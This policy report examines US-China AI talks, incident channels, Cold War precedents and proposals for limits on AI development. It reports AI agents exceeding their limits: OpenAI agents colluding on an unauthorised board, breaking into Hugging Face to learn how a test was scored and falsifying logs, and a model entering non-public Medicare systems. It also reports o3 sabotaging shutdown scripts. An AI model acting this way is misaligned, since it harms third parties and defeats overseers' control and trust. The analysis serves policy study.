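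Baker's argument depends on the preparations, and by April 2026 the most important one was still missing. Ansari cites a finding that nobody had a working prototype of the on-chip methods. Nuclear verification also had more time to improve. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and the agreement on its wider powers came in 1997, and over those years the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stayed about the same. Baker thought in 2023 that states would pay less for AI verification than for nuclear verification because they considered AI a lesser threat. That may have changed since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a greater willingness to pay would strengthen his case.

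### Checking algorithms and research

Chip inspections can do little to stop training methods from improving. An agreement that limited training runs but not research would weaken every year, as the table of training times shows. Daley also notes that reasoning models can gain abilities from using more compute while they answer, without any new training run.

Scher lists 28 ways to support or check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Many involve watching people and organisations. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI program could read a company's code and report nothing except possible violations. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion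 since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for people who reveal secret state projects and for their families.

Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever used this right. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening employees.

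The main difficulty is that many useful experiments use so few chips that inspectors could not find them. Scher argues that a ban would work mostly by discouraging people. Companies and investors would leave the field, and most researchers would not risk prison. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure is little help in judging a secret government project, whose researchers would have the state's protection.

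AI models may soon do much of this research. Copies of a model are harder to find than human researchers, and they can't become whistleblowers. But inspectors could monitor them constantly, with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way would raise. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current verification methods would withstand attempts by superhuman AI to defeat them.

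## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of these agreements limits what either country may build or provides for verification.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the conversation drifted towards trade and politics because the Americans had brought technical experts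 and the Chinese had brought political officials. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* criticises both governments because neither gave responsibility for the talks to an institution that could test frontier models and act on the results. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president in January 2025.

In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment doesn't cover conventional weapons, or AI that advises the person making the decision, and an outsider would struggle to check whether either side kept to it. It was easy to accept, since neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its promise conditional on the other's. In mid-2026, the Asia Society still counted the Lima commitment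 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### From Busan to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025 and reached an understanding on trade. China then suspended some restrictions on mineral exports for a year, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The meeting matters for AI mainly because the AI talks later grew out of the trade negotiations.

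Interest in AI talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access, but Amodei refused.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, which is a non-proliferation aim. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a phrase that commits China only to talks. Beijing listed the dialogue among the summit's formal results, but Washington had published no matching statement when the Asia Society wrote its analysis.

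In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during these trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier, so this dialogue was the first only within the trade mechanism.

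Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording comes from *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
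|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |

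The two accounts are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together and disagreed only about the name. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the channel can cover existing models. It would cover none of them if the word had its usual meaning of AI far more capable than any human. The more serious gap is that neither account defines an incident.

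The governments also differ on how important the bilateral talks are. When asked whether the talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next exchange to cover testing models before release and ways of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

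### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The broader version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the narrower one might not.

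No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese account called for keeping the technology under human control, which is consistent with what Bessent said but doesn't confirm it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement but has a weaker status, because it rests on one American official's description.

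Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism, but by early December neither government appears to have published an account of such a session. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, so the governments may count that meeting as the promised exchange. The status of the incident channel is also uncertain. Both governments said in September that they had agreed to establish it, but in November The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to "explore" a way of notifying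 each other, with its scope and operation still unclear.

Because the AI talks use the trade mechanism, a trade dispute could interrupt them. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and China extended its suspension of the mineral restrictions by only two months. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

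### What the channel is for

Two incidents in 2026 show why governments might need an incident channel. In both, AI agents entered computer systems outside the company running them.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters, as cited by VOA.

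In the other case, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time and reported finding no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States, but China would have more if the same thing happened to one of its ministries. Christopher LaRoche, writing about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

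The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it would be to give a quick warning. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government could not have explained the attack for at least nine days after it began, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved. A channel therefore has to carry questions from the country under attack as well as warnings from the country where the agents came from.

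### How a warning would have to travel

Suppose an American company's AI agents enter a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell an American official, who has to decide that the event is serious enough to report. The official then has to reach a Chinese counterpart who can pass the message on to the hospital. If any of these steps fails, the attack could continue or Beijing could misread it.

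Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow for a hospital under attack. Trump's June 2026 executive order encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. This access is voluntary and intended for finding dangerous capabilities, so it would not by itself alert officials to an escaped agent.

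The governments also need to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asks whether the definition would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has a good reason to report its own accidents, but it is very unlikely to give notice of an attack it has ordered. If criminals carry out an attack, the two governments could use the channel to help establish that neither of them was responsible.

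Another problem is where to set the threshold for sending a message. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The Australian intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many messages that officials stop treating them as urgent. With a high threshold, a government might discover an intrusion in one of its ministries and hear nothing from the other side, which is the situation the channel is supposed to prevent. One solution would be to report minor intrusions at the technical level and send only the dangerous ones to the leaders. Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders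 quickly.

Each government also has to name an office that will answer. The Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with authority. CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but companies work with it voluntarily and it can't stop a release. Bessent has the president's trust, but the Treasury has little background in AI and he has a small staff. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries and the army all have some responsibility for AI, and none is clearly in charge of assessing frontier models.

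The victim might not believe even a prompt message. A state that had attacked deliberately could call the attack an accident, and the victim couldn't rely on logs that the agents might have falsified. The sender could support its claim by identifying the accounts and machines the agents had used, shutting them down and helping to repair the damage. But those details could expose weaknesses in its systems or show what its best models can do. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

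### Three Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963. They chose a teleprinter line because written messages are easier to translate accurately than speech, and each promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. President Johnson used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a US ship that Israeli forces had attacked, not to join the war.

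The hotline left it to the leaders to decide what was worth a message. Two later agreements were more specific.

| Agreement | What it required | Connection with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A permanent link, with prompt delivery to the head of government | The partial test ban followed in August, after years of separate negotiations |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Immediate notice of certain nuclear incidents, and advance notice of missile launches towards the other country that would go beyond the launching country's territory | Came out of the SALT talks, eight months before SALT I |
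| Incidents at Sea agreement, May 1972 | No mock attacks or dangerous manoeuvres near the other side's ships, warnings of hazardous exercises, and annual reviews | Signed the day before SALT I, but never led to limits on the two navies |

The accidents agreement is the closest model for an AI incident channel. It required notice of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk. The agreement therefore required a government to send messages even when it didn't know what had happened. The Hugging Face attack suggests an AI channel would need the same requirement. Both governments also promised to maintain their own precautions against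 accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The duty to report is harder to copy for AI because most American AI agents belong to private companies, whereas both governments could order their officers to report a nuclear accident.

During the 1960s, Soviet and American warships collided and pointed weapons at each other. The Incidents at Sea agreement banned such behaviour and had the navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s. An AI version might forbid companies to let agents reach the open internet during hacking tests, which could prevent incidents that the two countries could otherwise only report to each other.

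There is little historical evidence that small measures lead to limits, although the dates in the table might suggest it. The Cuban crisis gave both governments a reason to want a hotline and a test ban, so the hotline need not have led to the test ban. The accidents agreement came out of negotiations on limits. The agreement on naval incidents was useful for decades but did not lead to any limit on ships.

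American and Chinese military contacts have followed the naval pattern. The two armed forces have had a consultative agreement on maritime safety since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. They reviewed how they were applying those rules in Shanghai in November 2026 and held separate talks on crisis communication in Washington that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. These contacts have not produced limits on forces, and an open line does not guarantee an answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

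### How much more is possible

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a few dangers from AI models, such as cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Matt Sheehan calls this approach "parallel", meaning that each country takes precautions for its own reasons without waiting for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude from the talks export controls, China's access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open-weight models. They think Beijing would see that pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

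This format has a good chance of surviving because it requires little of either side. It suits problems that each government wants to solve regardless of what the other does, such as preventing a company's agents from escaping. It can't produce precautions that a government would take only if its rival did too, and pacing could be one of those.

In an article that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, McGuire argued for agreements that would go further, probably placing "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. But after the September summit, he said that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He reasons that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He could still want the broader agreements without expecting them.

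Chan thinks Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead, but Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University expects the governments to begin by comparing how they see the risks.

Events have gone somewhat further than MacCarthy and Schonander expected in July. They thought Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious, though they allowed for urgent contact between scheduled meetings. Two months later, the two governments announced an incident channel without red lines.

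The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to combine technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests that biological and nuclear misuse may be an easier starting point than cyberattacks, because neither country wants third parties to gain those capabilities. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, and China's own AI safety framework lists the same kinds of misuse. Cyber operations are more sensitive because Washington accuses China of targeting American infrastructure and stealing technology. But both incidents that gave the channel its purpose were computer intrusions, so it can't be useful if the governments avoid that subject.

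## Proposals for binding limits and the objections to them

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI development, but several groups have described what such limits could look like. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slower, joint path for AI development called Plan A. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes only that the two governments begin to discuss pacing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each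 other by threatening sabotage instead of making an agreement.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who starts | How others come in | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | United States and China | Security and AI access for members; export controls and sanctions for others | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack |
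| Plan A | How capable AI may become, under a rising ceiling | United States and China | A share of the AI, the data centres and the wealth | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |
| Center for American Progress | Nothing yet | United States and China | Washington consults its allies | No penalty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any state's bid for dominance through superintelligence | Nobody signs | Controls on chips and weights keep AI from rogue actors | Sabotage |

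### The draft treaty against superintelligence

The limits in MIRI's proposed treaty are far below the compute used to train today's frontier models. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that upper limit. The treaty would also ban post-training, which improves an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

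Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier for Meta's chips, 16 H100s would need about five years for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, but only six months for 10²³ FLOP of post-training. The rule would therefore be much better at stopping people from training new models than from improving existing ones.

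The treaty also restricts research that would let developers train equally capable models with much less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, then in five years 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at that rate. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research, but they fear that otherwise even home computers would eventually become dangerous.

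Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council would govern by unanimous agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. A technical body would monitor chips, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run above 10²² FLOP. A country suspected of a breach would have five days to answer questions. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

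Members could also attack a facility that was developing superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after other means had failed. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and end the attack once the work stopped.

MIRI's unanimity rule would presumably let the United States or China block a finding against itself. The other would then have to act alone, relying on its own intelligence agencies. The Baruch Plan allowed no veto over punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected it. MIRI's rule would be easier for the two powers to accept, but it would bind them less. It should work better against smaller countries, which the two could confront together.

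A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that time, the other members could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of several years of solving safety problems and governments had strong protection against misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that everyone would go without the benefits of better models.

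*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips themselves to enforce such a limit. A chip might stop after a fixed number of operations, or need a new licence to keep running. This would prevent violations as well as detect them, but some of the necessary hardware is not ready.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would allow faster progress than MIRI would, partly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

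Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, describes how the two governments take control of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit. Both governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the best human experts. Over the following years, they use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

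The paper estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China has about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, including smuggled ones, about 19,000 would go undetected, enough to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in two months. The paper calculates that a secret project of this kind would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate relies partly on manufacturers' sales records, which are least useful for smuggled chips. If a tenth of China's estimated 400,000 smuggled chips stayed hidden, that would be about 40,000, twice what the plan allows for. But large data centres are hard to hide, however their owners got the chips.

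If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more compute for a new race than when they signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the data centres built since the deal should therefore be destroyed if it fails. Algorism explains in an essay that each country's newest computers would be within the other's reach, so a country that cheated would lose the advantage it wanted. The 1972 treaty on missile defences used a similar idea by leaving both the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation.

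Plan A also limits economic growth to one doubling a year, through tradable permits for compute. Without this limit, a difference in growth rates could restart the arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's over ten years.

Under Plan A, other countries would get access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they would have little say in writing them. The paper puts the chance that governments adopt something like this plan at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

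*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how the governments would monitor compute but not how they would make decisions. For example, they would have to agree on when to raise the ceiling, and one government might think a model safe when the other did not.

Another dispute is about Plan A's requirement that companies publish how they train their models, which is meant to let outsiders check for dangers and competitors catch up. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware. The reader would prefer that Chinese and American officials watch the research in secret. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it without the other noticing.

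Neither publication nor secrecy solves the problem if such a method exists. Plan A is meant to slow the search for better methods, but it is less strict than MIRI's research ban. One author says that a stricter option in the scenario, Plan S, "might even be better". Kokotajlo's group and MIRI therefore disagree less about the danger than about how long governments could maintain a ban.

### Smaller steps

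The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, did not expect a treaty from the September talks. It asked the two governments to set up an "AI red phone", define the threats that would justify slowing AI development, form a working group on pacing, and publish research on keeping AI under control. It also wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement about the danger of losing control of AI.

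At the September summit, the two governments accepted the least demanding parts of the proposal, the incident channel and further talks. Neither government's account appears to have mentioned pacing or defined a threat.

The Center for American Progress argues that publishing safety research would help the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies might use the research to make their open-weight models safer, and those models spread worldwide. This is a good argument for sharing safety methods, but it doesn't apply to slowing AI development, because a country that slows down alone can lose its lead.

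China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests limiting new releases so that when a model is clearly more dangerous than any before it, its owner gives others time to repair their defences. China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, though it left Chinese organisations out. The article proposes letting important Chinese companies test their software with Mythos under the supervision of Anthropic's engineers.

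### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), considers what a country would do if its rival came close to building superintelligence. The rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control, so the country has a reason to stop the project in either case. It could hack the computers, secretly sabotage the training or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expects such attacks has less reason to start such a project.

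The authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. According to Hatz, their strategy also aims to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by protecting chips, weights and models. This last part doesn't depend on sabotage, but it would achieve little if companies kept publishing the weights of dangerous models.

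The main criticism is that a government would not know when to strike. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been obvious. To prevent superintelligence, a government has to act before it exists, and a satellite can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or a harmless one.

As with treaty monitoring, most alarms could be false. Suppose one large training run in 20 would really give a country a decisive advantage. If spies flagged nine in ten of those runs but also one in ten of the others, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Progress may also be gradual, with no single run that matters.

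*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on related dangers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk of war comes from a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals have. Karl Mueller adds that a government may attack because it believes a rival is about to achieve AGI, even if it is wrong, and that threats of retaliation do little to deter attacks that nobody can trace.

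James Fearon's paper in the same collection also casts doubt on the strategy, arguing that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block all its missiles. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be less dangerous than Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would remain extremely risky. Hatz also describes work by Baum and colleagues in which a country deters attacks on its data centres by threatening to retaliate. If this threat were credible, it would weaken the threat of sabotage.

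Supporters of deterrence can answer that it doesn't need an exact line. A government that isn't sure when its rivals would strike may stop well short of the danger, and small cyberattacks carry less risk than bombs. But the same uncertainty could lead governments to hide their projects, which would leave rivals with worse evidence about them.

Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race would be more stable, because countries would know sooner how they compared with one another. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed already makes companies neglect safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Governments in a close race also have no obvious reason to become more open.

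MIRI's treaty and Plan A also ultimately rely on the threat of destruction, but inspectors would supply the evidence before anyone attacked. Agreement and deterrence are therefore less opposed than they first appear, because a threat of sabotage is more believable, and an attack is less likely to hit the wrong target, when each side knows what is in the other's data centres.

### Is AI too general to limit?

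Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, call AI arms control a category error. They argue that treaties can count and cap missiles because a missile has one purpose, whereas the same AI model can write a legal brief, help with a fraud and design a protein without any change an inspector could see. In their view, the competition depends on computing time, model weights, skilled people and electricity, and no treaty can inspect or cap these. According to a note at the end of their article, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

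Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reach a similar conclusion in the RAND volume. They say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors could not check one without seeing the other.

MIRI replies that a treaty can limit the size of a training run without knowing what the model is for. Inspectors would not have to tell a legal assistant from a weapon, because the cap would apply to both. They could count chips, which are physical goods, and use the methods described earlier to check how the chips were used. This answers the claim that there is nothing to count. However, a cap also stops useful models, and the more useful they are, the harder it becomes to keep governments in the agreement.

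Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires governments to keep track of compute. They want strict controls on selling chips to China, on renting them to Chinese companies and on the chips already in use. However, an embargo helps the United States even if many chips get through, while a treaty may fail if one large project evades it.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to sell to governments and to keep access to large markets. The distinction would make limits on weapons easier to verify, but it would do nothing about a civilian model that escaped its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

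### Would limits favour China?

Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China would gain from limits. American courts and officials would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind, so it gains whenever others slow down. They add that Germany broke the disarmament terms of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles while the other powers looked on, and that the Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping arms control agreements.

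Efforts to verify Soviet compliance with arms treaties had successes and failures. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. But the Soviet Union had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected.

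An AI treaty without inspections would probably fail, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. A verified cap on training has better prospects because large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but a ban on research would be much harder to check. Better inspection would not have helped in Germany's case, because the other powers knew about the violations and chose not to act.

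Plan A accepts that limits would favour China and suggests that Beijing might sign for this reason, since it would exchange a race it is losing for a tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the same concessions would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the United States insisted on keeping its lead, China would see the deal as containment, and even good verification would not settle which country should be ahead.

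Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens its owner much more than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on the country that built it, and a president can't easily use it to become a dictator at home. AI might turn on the country that built it or make it possible for a president to become a dictator. The United States could therefore gain from a tie even if China gained more.

How strong this answer is depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an American government values winning the race at 100, an agreed tie at 60 and losing at 20, and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Without any danger from AI, racing is worth 84, so the government refuses the tie. Now suppose that racing carries a risk d of a catastrophe worth −X, and that the agreement removes this risk. Racing is then worth

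84 × (1 − d) − d × X

At a risk of 10 per cent, the tie is better only if X is more than 156, so the catastrophe has to be over one and a half times as bad as winning is good. At 30 per cent, the tie is better even if X is zero.

Scher and colleagues say that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. In this example they are right if officials believe the figure, because almost anyone would think extinction is far worse than victory is good. But experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. An agreement might also remove only part of the danger, as Kokotajlo's own figure of 15 per cent suggests.

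Dodge and Hochberg don't deny that AI could be dangerous. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When testers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. They nevertheless conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China the means to follow. This could preserve the American lead for some years, but they estimate that the supply chain gives America and its allies the power to hold China back for perhaps five to ten years. Going faster also would not fix models that resist their owners.

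### What the two governments say

The Trump administration has rejected international limits from the start. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he was not there "to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity. In September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump opposed "globalist regulation" in November.

Bessent's argument depends on what China would do, so a verified Chinese promise to slow down should in principle answer it. The Center for American Progress notes that he might oppose a pause anyway, in which case China's refusal would be only a convenient reason.

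The administration is less opposed to controls at home. According to the Center for American Progress, it has in practice created a secret licensing system, although the scheme is officially voluntary. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models are exempt, so the United States has restricted some American models more than Chinese ones while refusing to negotiate a common rule.

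China's public statements are more favourable to international governance. When Xi opened the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, he called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. It says that China and the United States should work together on governing AI, which shows that Chinese experts want cooperation but doesn't commit the government.

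Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV set out the clearest conditions in a post that observers widely read as a signal from Beijing. CCTV asked Washington to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also said that the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies, and that Anthropic should accept outside audits before anyone asked China to restrict its models. It left open the possibility of joint testing and of regulating capabilities that could cause serious harm.

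None of these statements offers a cap on Chinese training or accepts foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. China could still support a narrow rule on, say, cyberattacks and reject a general limit as an attempt to hold it back. The Global Times rejected Amodei's pacing proposal on those grounds.

China also wants a larger part in writing the rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says that China hopes to build alternative institutions. Dodge and Hochberg consider this a way for China to spread technology to its partners and delay the United States. The Center for American Progress sees a more basic reason for China to want AI controlled. A rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries more about a reckless American company than about Chinese ones. If so, Beijing has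 a selfish reason to accept some limits, which is a firmer basis for an agreement than goodwill.

### Which uses of nuclear history survive

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology applies most strongly to plans that copy a nuclear institution. Hatz finds that many writers propose an IAEA for AI, but most also see serious problems with the idea. They point out that the two technologies differ, that the IAEA has trouble enforcing its own rules, and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger of AI.

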